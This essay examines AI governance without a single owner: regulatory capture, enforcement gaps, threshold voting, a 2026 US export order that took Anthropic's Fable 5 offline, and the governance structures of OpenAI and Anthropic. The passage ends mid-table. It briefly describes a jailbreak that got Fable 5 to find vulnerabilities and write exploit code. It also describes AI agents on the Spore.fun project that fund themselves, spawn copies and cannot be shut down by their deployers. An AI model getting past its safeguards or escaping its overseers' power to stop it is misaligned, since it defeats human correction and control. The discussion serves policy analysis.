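# AI governance without a single owner: preventing capture and keeping rules enforceable

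## What capture, ownership and enforcement mean in AI governance

AI governance is the set of laws, company policies, technical standards and looser norms that guide how people build and use artificial intelligence. Gasser, in *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field*, includes everything from ethical principles to binding treaties. He uses Elinor Ostrom's term "polycentric" to describe the field, because many bodies make decisions, their responsibilities overlap, and none has the final say on everything.

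One company usually controls a given AI system, though no one company controls the whole field. It trains the model, runs it on servers it owns or rents, writes the rules of use and can switch it off. This worries people because the company may run the system for its own benefit, and because a government that wants the system needs to pressure only one company. Some proposals would therefore spread control among the members of a foundation, trustees who must agree before anything changes, holders of voting tokens, or anyone who downloads a copy.

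*Is Decentralized AI Safer?* (Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan, 2022) made an early case for decentralised AI governance. It used the example of a 2018 petition in which about 4,000 Google employees persuaded management to give up a military contract. The employees had no vote, so management could reverse the decision at any time. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that decides by votes of token holders and often has no legal entity, could have made the same decision binding. Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan worked at Algovera, a group that funds AI projects in this way, but they acknowledged drawbacks, including that such a system might be difficult to shut down.

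A regulator who wants to stop a harmful practice needs somebody to order or fine, and a victim who wants compensation needs somebody to sue. A design that leaves no single party in charge may also leave them nobody to act against.

### Capture by a company and capture by a state

Capture of an AI system, shared or private, means that one company, person or state gains the power to set or waive the system's rules for its own ends. The older literature uses the word more narrowly, for what industries do to their regulators. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist George Stigler, who held that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to AI, describing capture as industry co-opting a regulatory regime so that the regime puts private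 welfare before public welfare.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to catalogue regulatory capture in AI. Birhane and colleagues sorted AI companies' tactics into 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances in 100 news articles published around four events: the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The most common kinds were attempts to shape the public story ("regulation stifles innovation") and violations or contentious readings of existing law. The count does not measure how captured AI regulation is, and Birhane and colleagues say they did not set out to measure that. Much of what they count is influence or attempted influence, such as a company complaining about red tape in a newspaper. A company has captured regulation only when it can decide what a rule says or whether the rule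 applies to it.

A company can also capture rules without capturing a regulator. If a committee sets the rules for a technical protocol and one firm controls most of the committee's votes, that firm has captured the protocol, even if every public authority remains independent.

Nationalisation, or capture by a state, is usefully defined as a state taking ownership or effective control of a private or shared system, whether by seizure, shares, vetoes or binding orders. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* argues that the process usually starts with equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government contracts, export controls and national-security vetoes, and rarely with seizure. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* lays out a likely American sequence. The state first demands reports, model evaluations and disclosure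 of large computing clusters. It then gains a say over certain releases and over who may use a model. Next, it integrates the laboratory into its own operations through classified projects and priority access to hardware. It takes over outright only if all these steps fail or a crisis intervenes. According to the same article, China has less need of formal seizure because the state already steers its laboratories through licensing, procurement and the allocation of computing power. In both countries, share ownership reveals little about who makes a laboratory's decisions.

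Not every government order is an act of capture. A safety regulator that blocks a dangerous release and a ruling party that wants a critic's account closed may send their orders to the same office under the same statute, and the company may comply with both. The orders differ in purpose, but outsiders can seldom observe purposes. It is easier to ask who has the power and what limits it. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) takes this approach, borrowing the political philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of non-domination, which locates the wrong in anyone's capacity to exercise arbitrary power over others, whether or not they have used it yet. The paper is concerned with protocol designers, wealthy token holders and the operators of a network's most powerful computers, but the test applies equally well to governments. The definition of capture above likewise depends on whether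 someone has gained the power, not on whether they have used it.

### Three things that "owner" runs together

Owning an AI system can mean having legal title, technical control or legal responsibility. Legal title covers the rights that property and company law recognise, such as copyright in the code or shares in the firm. Technical control is the practical power to change the system or stop it, which belongs to whoever has the passwords, the signing keys or the machines. Legal responsibility falls on whoever a court or regulator can order, fine or sue over what the system does. In an ordinary software company, one legal person has all three, so the word "owner" is clear, but in other arrangements different parties may hold them.

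In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum described "ownership without liability": software firms were strengthening their property rights while avoiding liability for the damage their products did. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper et al., 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, found the same pattern in machine learning. Vendors invoke trade secrets to keep independent auditors out, and their terms of service disclaim liability. The paper also distinguishes moral accountability, which means stepping forward to answer for a harm, from liability, which means compensating the victim. A party can be liable without being morally accountable, because the law can impose strict liability, which makes a party pay without proof of fault. For enforcement, an accountable party is any identifiable person or organisation that an authority can order, fine or sue over a system, whether or not it is morally to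 blame.

A developer can own an AI model without controlling it. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download, run and alter its trained parameters. The developer may keep the copyright, but as Hu and Rong point out, no one can recall the altered copies once they circulate.

Control is harder to see when it doesn't come from legal ownership. On a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, an account is just a pair of cryptographic keys. Clifton and colleagues note that one person can easily run many accounts and make control look distributed when it isn't. That person might not own a company or appear in any register.

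Finally, someone can be responsible without having control. Some legal scholars propose a human-owned corporation that AI agents operate, so that victims have somebody to sue. Hu and Rong object that the owners might then pay for the conduct of agents they cannot stop.

A system is ownerless, in the strict sense, when no single party holds the legal right or the technical power to change, sell or stop it. The CLARITY Act, a US bill on digital assets, would write a similar definition into law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Crypto Legislation*, the bill defines a "mature" blockchain as one "not controlled by any person or group of persons under common control". One criterion is that certain holders must have less than 20% of the outstanding units. The Senate had not enacted the bill when it adjourned in August 2026, according to the Shadow SEC (2026), which opposes it.

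The bill rightly tests for control rather than legal title, but the test is only as reliable as the regulator's knowledge of who is behind the accounts. Because maturity brings an exemption from some registration duties, an issuer would gain by appearing ownerless, whether or not it is.

### What ordinary regulation takes for granted

Fines, licences and safety assessments all rely on telling somebody what to do. Hu and Rong call this "normative address" and list four conditions it presupposes.

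1. Identifiability: there is a person or organisation whom an authority can instruct, license or sanction over the system's behaviour.
2. Detectability: the authority can observe and document whether that party complies.
3. Jurisdiction: some governing body has legitimate authority over the party.
4. Responsiveness: the party can understand the demand and act on it, and its action is enough to change what the system does.

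The conditions apply equally to rules that take effect before a release and to punishment afterwards. For example, a compulsory safety assessment requires a developer who can submit to it.

Each condition can fail separately. Identifiability is lost when people under pseudonyms adapt an open-weight model and release it through smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that run as written and can be built so that nobody can change them. Courts have experimented with serving legal papers by sending a digital token to an anonymous account, but this does not reveal whose account it is. Detectability suffers when a system runs inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor whose contents even the machine's administrator cannot read. For jurisdiction, Hu and Rong give the example of Bitcoin mining, which moved to other countries after China banned it in 2021.

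The fourth condition includes two requirements, and most of Hu and Rong's argument depends on the second. A developer may understand the order and want to obey it but have no way to change the running system.

They derive two failures from this. In an accountability gap, an authority can find no accountable party. They distinguish this from the familiar problem of "many hands", in which dozens of engineers and suppliers contribute to a harm and nobody can work out how to divide the blame, but the people exist and a court can call them. In an incapacitation gap, the authority finds an accountable party, but penalising that party does not stop the system. Their example is Tornado Cash, a currency-mixing program that kept running after a court sentenced its co-founder to more than five years in prison. The gaps can occur separately. For example, an AI agent whose operator nobody can name has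 an accountability gap even if a host could switch it off.

The two can also occur together. Hu and Rong describe Spore.fun, a project whose AI agents run in sealed hardware on a decentralised computing market. The agents issue their own tokens, pay their own computing bills and launch offspring once their market value passes a threshold. Hu and Rong report that the project has produced five generations of agents, and that the original deployers cannot inspect the agents, seize their funds or terminate them.

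Hu and Rong hold that either gap is enough to defeat governance by normative address. That claim is too strong if "defeat" means that the law has no effect. Their paper cites a finding that sanctions sharply reduced the volume passing through Tornado Cash because intermediaries complied. An intermediary is a host, exchange, cloud provider or distributor that people use to reach a system and that a state can compel. Enforceability, meaning how far authorities can detect, penalise and stop a breach, is better thought of as a matter of degree. Even the Spore.fun agents depend on somebody's processors, and Hu and Rong concede that the makers of sealed hardware are parties a regulator can address. Their remedy, building rules into the protocols that agents run on, relies on such parties.

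They are more convincing on substitution. They divide an AI system into six layers (the model, its training, the computing hardware, the software that turns the model into an agent, the agent's identity, and ownership) and argue that enforcement can suffer even if no layer is fully decentralised. An agent on an ordinary cloud server is easy to stop today. But if its operators can move it to an anonymous computing market next week, an order to the cloud provider stops it only until then. Enforcement therefore depends mainly on how hard it is to replace the part that a state can reach, which varies between systems.

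The two gaps correspond only to the first condition and the second half of the fourth, so they do not explain every enforcement failure. A regulator may also fail to detect a breach, or the offender may be in a country that will not cooperate. These failures also happen with conventional companies that have a known address and a working off switch, so dispersed control may make them worse or may have nothing to do with them.

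### Five trustees

Some of the trade-off is arithmetic. Suppose a group of trustees can change a system's rules and punish those who break them, but only when enough trustees agree. The number who must agree is the approval threshold.

Software can enforce such a threshold, so nobody has to be trusted to count votes. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, showed how to split a cryptographic key among *n* people so that any *k* of them can rebuild it but *k* − 1 learn nothing about it. If the threshold is three of five trustees, the key is the number *a* in a random curve *q*(*x*) = *a* + *bx* + *cx*², and each trustee gets a different point on the curve. Three points determine the curve and so reveal *a*. Shamir does the arithmetic modulo a prime number, so two points leave every possible value of *a* equally likely. His example was a company that signs its cheques with a digital key.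 Under a three-signature rule, a dishonest executive needs two accomplices. He also pointed out that if every member must consent, each has a veto that can paralyse the group, whereas a well-chosen threshold lets a large enough majority act and a large enough minority block.

Now put numbers on it. They are illustrative and describe no real board. A captor can win over each trustee with probability 0.2. Each would vote for a justified sanction with probability 0.7. For the moment, what happens to one trustee has no bearing on the others. The chance that at least *k* of *n* trustees go a given way, when each does so with probability *p*, is

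P(at least *k*) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*^*j* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*), summed from *j* = *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *j*) counts the ways of choosing *j* trustees out of *n*. For the capture of three out of five this gives 10 × 0.008 × 0.64, plus 5 × 0.0016 × 0.8, plus 0.00032, which comes to 0.058.

| Rule | Captor can act through the group | Justified sanction passes | Captor can block the group |
|---|---|---|---|
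| One trustee alone | 20% | 70% | 20% |
| Three of five | 5.8% | 84% | 5.8% |
| Four of five | 0.7% | 53% | 26% |
| Five of five | 0.03% | 17% | 67% |

Replacing a single trustee with a majority vote among five cuts the risk of capture by more than two thirds and makes justified sanctions more likely to pass. Requiring more than a majority reduces the risk of capture further but makes justified sanctions less likely to pass. If four of the five must agree, the risk of capture falls to under 1%, but a justified sanction passes only about half the time, less often than with a single trustee. If all five must agree, it passes about one time in six.

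The last column strengthens the case against near-unanimity. Capture includes the power to waive rules, and a captor who only wants to escape punishment can do so by blocking the group's decisions, without controlling it. Under a five-of-five rule, one friendly trustee is enough to block a decision, and the chance of finding at least one is 67%. Near-unanimity also leaves the group more vulnerable to lost keys. A three-of-five group can still act after losing two key pieces, but a five-of-five group that loses one can never act again. If the group's key was the only means of changing the system, the loss accidentally leaves the system without an owner.

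Majority rule improves both figures only because 0.2 is below one half and 0.7 is above it. If the trustees were timid, and each would support a justified sanction with probability 0.4, a majority of five would pass it only 32% of the time, compared with 40% for a single trustee.

It also depends on independence. The reasoning is the same as in Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) observe that the theorem's premise of independent voters is "notoriously violated". They prove that under more defensible premises, large groups still do better than small ones but remain fallible at any size.

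Trustees are most obviously not independent when one state can press all five at once, perhaps because they live under its laws or work for firms that need its contracts. Suppose this pressure has a 20% chance of succeeding and, when it succeeds, sways all five. The probability of capture is then 20% under every rule in the table, so a higher threshold gives no extra protection but still makes justified sanctions harder to pass. A board that required unanimity would be as easy to capture as a single trustee and would pass a justified sanction 17% of the time instead of 70%.

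Even an occasional shared threat can greatly weaken the protection of a high threshold. If the trustees face a shared threat of this kind in one case out of ten and separate threats in the other nine, the probability of capture under the unanimity rule rises from 0.03% to 2%, a more than sixtyfold increase. Under the majority rule, it rises only from 5.8% to 7.2%. High thresholds lose more protection because their low capture rates depend almost entirely on the trustees being independent. Independence also fails when one person secretly holds several keys. Someone who holds three of the five can satisfy a three-of-five rule alone.

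To resist capture, the trustees should live in different countries and depend on different employers. But a regulator who needs three of them to act may then have to obtain orders in three legal systems, which would make the third of Hu and Rong's conditions harder to meet.

### Five questions for any system

This kind of arithmetic requires probabilities that nobody has for a real institution. But one can usually establish who holds which powers by asking the same five questions about a company, a foundation, a registry or a blockchain.

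1. Who can change the rules? The answer should name the people who can do it in practice, with their approval threshold, since they are the ones a would-be captor has to win over.
2. Whom can a state order? This covers intermediaries as well as developers. It also shows whether one government can reach enough of the decision-makers at once to make their number irrelevant.
3. Whom can a regulator, court or victim penalise? If there is nobody, the system has an accountability gap. The person who pays may have neither title nor control.
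4. Does the penalty stop the conduct? If it falls on somebody and the system carries on as before, there is an incapacitation gap. Partial effects count here, such as a fall in use after intermediaries withdraw.
5. Can users leave or fork? A fork is a copy of open software or an open network that continues under different control. Where forking is cheap, a captor may win the original and watch its users go. A group that a court has just ordered to stop can leave by the same door.

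## The June 2026 US order to Anthropic: control through one accountable company

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, is the baseline case. It owns its most powerful models, keeps their trained parameters on servers it controls, and answers to courts and regulators for what it does with them. Its share structure divides power inside the company, but a government can still deal with it as a single organization. In June 2026 the US government sent Anthropic a letter, and two models went offline worldwide the same evening.

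### From launch to shutdown

The models were Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model that finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of vetted partners could use it, for defensive work.

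Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and the supplier of much of its computing power, had found a way past Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this on a call with White House officials about something else, and that they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

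The next day, Friday 12 June, officials phoned Anthropic at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The models stayed up. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own foreign staff, use either model anywhere in the world. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone by about 10 p.m.

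On 26 June, Lutnick let organisations named in an annex to a second letter use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he kept the right to change the list "at any time". He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to general sale the next day.

All four of Hu and Rong's conditions for ordinary regulation held here. The government knew whom to write to, anyone could check whether the models were still running, the company was under US jurisdiction, and its compliance was enough to stop the models.

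### Two accounts of the jailbreak

A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Both sides accept that Amazon's researchers found one, but disagree about how dangerous it was and how Anthropic responded.

Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports the government's account, given by White House adviser David Sacks. He said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had got through the guardrails that separate the consumer product from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. When Amodei refused, it "reluctantly" issued the order. Semafor added that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. But *How a warning from Amazon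 led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) notes that Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised the matter with it.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described the technique as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. This had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known. Anthropic later gave other models the tasks from Amazon's report, and several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code showing how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Anthropic also maintains the government had explicitly approved Fable's launch.

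Anthropic has the stronger argument about severity. It named the models it tested, so others can repeat the comparison, while officials released no results of their own. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response was far out of proportion to the report's contents. But Anthropic did most of its testing after the order, so an official deciding on the afternoon of 12 June could not be sure that the same weakness would not allow something worse. Anthropic had also spent months telling the public that models of this class were too dangerous for general release. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports security researcher Peter Girnus's remark that the company had written the legal case against itself.

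The two sides also disagree about the hours before the letter. Officials say they spent much of Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. The company's source says the 1 p.m. call came without warning or details of the threat.

### A private letter and an untested reading of export law

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the Commerce Department's main authority for deciding which civilian technologies need an export licence. The department can issue public rules, or it can "inform" a single company by private letter that a certain kind of transaction needs a licence, effective immediately. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the department has often sent these "is-informed" letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The letter to Anthropic was broader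 than any previous one.

The public learned the wording only because Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it on 16 June. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick cited two provisions. One covers military-intelligence users in listed countries, including China and Russia, and is hard to reconcile with a ban on every foreign national. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this provision before (carried by Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

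It is also unclear whether using a model counts as exporting it, because the customer receives only an answer while the model's parameters stay on the company's servers. US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export". But the same Harvard essay cites a 2016 rule in which the department wrote that potential access is not a release, and notes that the department treats cloud computing as a service outside these regulations.

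*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) is more sympathetic to the government. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and Rozenshtein thinks some of a model's answers might qualify, such as instructions that would help a cyberattack. That would support a ban on certain answers more readily than a ban on all foreign use. He also notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, because the controls had not traditionally covered it.

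Anthropic obeyed the order before any court had ruled on its legality. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", and the company, recently valued at $965 billion, had just filed to sell shares to the public. A firm with so much to lose will usually obey a legally doubtful order first and contest it later. The legal limits on the power therefore did little to restrain it during the 18 days when it mattered. The Harvard essay cites a lawsuit that another company, Legion Legaltech, brought against the order.

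The department did not publish the letter or the evidence behind it. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) released. The members asked what facts showed a military-intelligence risk, who had done the technical evaluation, whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and who would decide when to restore access.

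Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, answered a few of these points at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reported that he denied the decision was based on a phone call and said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members pressed him on who had done the evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the department. Anthropic says researchers from that centre tested Fable's original and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order beforehand, and said the law did not require them to.

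### What Anthropic gave in return

According to press accounts in mid-June, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible with current methods. The government eventually accepted much less. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

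The other undertakings reach further. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) describes Lutnick's letter of 30 June, which recorded that Anthropic would look for and deal with security risks in the two models, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic's own post also lists early access for government testers to its most advanced models, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and a significant share of computing power for government testing and research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, but an order about two models had produced commitments about models that did not exist yet. Without a published standard for lifting the controls, outsiders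 cannot tell whether the terms were proportionate.

For four days at the end of June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick decided by name which outside organisations could use Mythos 5. This matches the stage in the Cairo Review's sequence towards nationalisation at which the state gains a say over releases and over who may use a model. Whether it amounts to capture depends partly on whether officials used the power for their own ends, and the evidence is mixed. They had a security reason, and they lifted the controls once Anthropic had a fix. But Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who was already in a dispute with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the order. An official told Axios, however, that no other model had reached Mythos's level. Under Hu and Rong's non-domination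 test, the officials' motive matters less than whether they could do it again, and Lutnick kept the power to do so.

### The voluntary framework and GPT-5.6

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that seemed to rule out this kind of control. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. All of this is voluntary, and the order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

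The disclaimer covers only powers that might arise from that section. A later clause preserves every authority that agencies already had under other laws, including export control. At the July hearing, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's voluntary path.

On 26 June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, about 20 according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it was limiting the release at the government's request and had told officials which partners were taking part. The Decoder reported that a memo by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". OpenAI complied, but objected publicly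 that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

A request like this is harder to challenge than Lutnick's letter. The letter cited provisions of law, so a court could compare it with the statute. A company that agrees to a request has no order to appeal, and its customers have even less basis for a challenge.

### The Pentagon dispute, where Anthropic did not yield

Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In early March the Pentagon formally notified the company that it was a supply-chain risk, under an authority normally reserved for foreign adversaries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows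 Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026). The designation put a $200 million contract at risk and barred defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work, although MeriTalk reported that they could still use it elsewhere.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two statutes to designate it a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in San Francisco held one designation unlawful, finding that the government had punished the company for its criticism. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's reasoning. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but said that whether the statute applied depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They reasoned that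 because the company builds restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter the model to block work the Pentagon considered authorised. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

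The majority considered Anthropic's technical control dangerous to the Pentagon as a customer. In June, that control let the Commerce Department switch off Fable by sending one letter.

The June order required something that Anthropic could do in an evening and would face prosecution for refusing. By contrast, the Pentagon asked it to agree to a contract, which it was free to decline, and as a company it could sue the government when officials punished it for declining. Anthropic lost business because of the Pentagon's penalty, but it kept its two exclusions. So a single owner does not guarantee that a government gets its way, because the owner may have the money, the lawyers and the will to refuse.

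### The case for speed and the case for a statute

Public rulemaking is slow, and if a model does help people carry out cyberattacks, it can do so while officials are still consulting. An is-informed letter takes effect on receipt, and the government can reverse it just as easily. Officials told Politico that the letter was a last resort after hours of asking. Kessler argued at the hearing that more regulation does not mean more national security.

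Critics accept that the government may need to stop a release, but they object to the lack of rules about when and how. Anthropic itself wants the government to have that power, under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee that questioned Kessler, complained that officials increasingly make major policy through private letters to individual companies. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the US has neither a trusted way to evaluate the security risks of these models nor proportionate remedies when it finds a problem. Rozenshtein wants Congress to write the standards.

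Anthropic has proposed a scale for scoring jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale measures how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score close to zero for what it adds to existing tools. Letting companies write the scale that would apply to them risks the kind of regulatory capture that Birhane and colleagues catalogue, so a regulator would need to test the scores independently.

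The need for speed justifies suspending the models on the first evening better than it justifies keeping them down for 18 days. A statute could let an official suspend a model at once but require the government to show its evidence to a judge within a few days, in closed session if necessary. Otherwise, the order would lapse. Under such a law, Fable would have gone offline just as quickly on 12 June, but the government would have had to defend its reasons while the models were still down.

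### Anthropic and the five questions

1. Who can change the rules? Anthropic's management can, for every user at once. Since 30 June it has also been committed to working with the government on protocols for its most advanced models.
2. Whom can a state order? Anthropic, and a single letter was enough. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer Fable 5 through their cloud services, and a state could order them too, but the US government did not need to.
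3. Whom can a regulator, court or victim penalise? Again Anthropic, which has a known address and a great deal of money.
4. Does the penalty stop the conduct? In June the threat alone did. In the Pentagon dispute the government imposed its penalty and the company kept its terms.
5. Can users leave or fork? They can leave, and Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout. They cannot fork Fable 5, because nobody outside the company has its parameters. Lawfare reported that a Japanese laboratory, Sakana, was soon advertising a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and that the American defence contractor Palantir was urging customers to use open-weight models, which are beyond any government's recall.

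## Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation: dividing control inside a company

The order the Commerce Department sent Anthropic in June 2026 bound the company regardless of who had chosen its directors. That choice matters much more when no government is giving orders and the company must decide whether to release a model that would make money but might be dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to keep investors from controlling that decision. OpenAI put its business under a charity, and Anthropic lets a group of trustees choose most of its board. Under both arrangements, regulators can still fine the company and victims can still sue it.

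Both businesses are public benefit corporations, a form of company that Delaware law offers to firms with a stated social purpose. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the company's purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The law does not rank the three. Under this duty, a board can defend delaying a profitable model, and it can usually defend releasing one too. Shareholders also elect the directors, as in any other company, unless the charter provides otherwise. The legal form alone therefore does little to restrain investors, and both companies have added to it.

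### OpenAI's charity and the attorneys general

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit's board, to raise money. A charity has no owners, and its directors must use its assets for its stated purpose, which in OpenAI's case is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Because there are no shareholders to sue directors who stray from that purpose, US states rely on the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, to enforce it. OpenAI's charity is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in California, and the attorneys general of both states have authority over it.

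In November 2023 the charity's board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had lost its confidence. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* explains that the board could do this only because its directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's employees, who held valuable equity, pressed for Altman's return, and nearly all the employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. He returned five days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

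Those directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, and no court overruled them. But they lacked practical control because the people who could build and run the models were free to leave, which could have left the charity in control of a company with no staff.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the charity's control and leave it with shares in the business. The following May, after talks with the two attorneys general, it announced that the charity would stay in charge. In October 2025 it completed a different reorganisation, the recapitalisation, which turned the business into a public benefit corporation. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. The Foundation also kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors, so its control does not depend on the size of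 its stake.

The attorneys general attached conditions. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model. The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings but may not serve on the board. The company must also notify the attorneys general of significant changes to its governance.

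The first of these conditions is stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation, which lets directors trade safety against profit. But the directors applying it had little independent oversight when the recapitalisation closed, because all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. The conditions gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors who were not on that board.

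The attorneys general can also agree to relax the terms they negotiated. A critic of OpenAI's structure told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised to see the company ask them to modify the October 2025 agreement if the structure lowered its valuation in a share sale. Charity law lets the attorneys general enforce OpenAI's mission, and investors cannot outvote them, but they are elected officials with many other duties and their own political interests.

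Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and provided much of its early money, tried to enforce the mission himself. In 2024 he sued, accusing Altman and others of abandoning the charity's purpose for profit. A donor usually has no legal right to sue (standing) over how a charity uses a gift, because enforcement is left to the attorney general. Musk argued that his donations had come with an understanding about their use and so had created a charitable trust that he could enforce. The federal court in Oakland let that claim go to trial. In May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding, so the trial produced no ruling on whether OpenAI had violated its charitable purpose.

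### Anthropic's five classes of share

Over the Thanksgiving weekend of 2023, just after Altman's return, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it could not, TIME reported. Anthropic divides power through its shares and has no parent charity.

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. A company must file this document before it sells shares to the American public. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company sold about 980 million shares at $83 each and that they began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. WBUR's *Anthropic begins trading on the Nasdaq* (2026) describes the offering as the largest on record.

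The public could buy only one of the five classes.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and others | One per share, but together only 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | On limited matters | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company that belongs to the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
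| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
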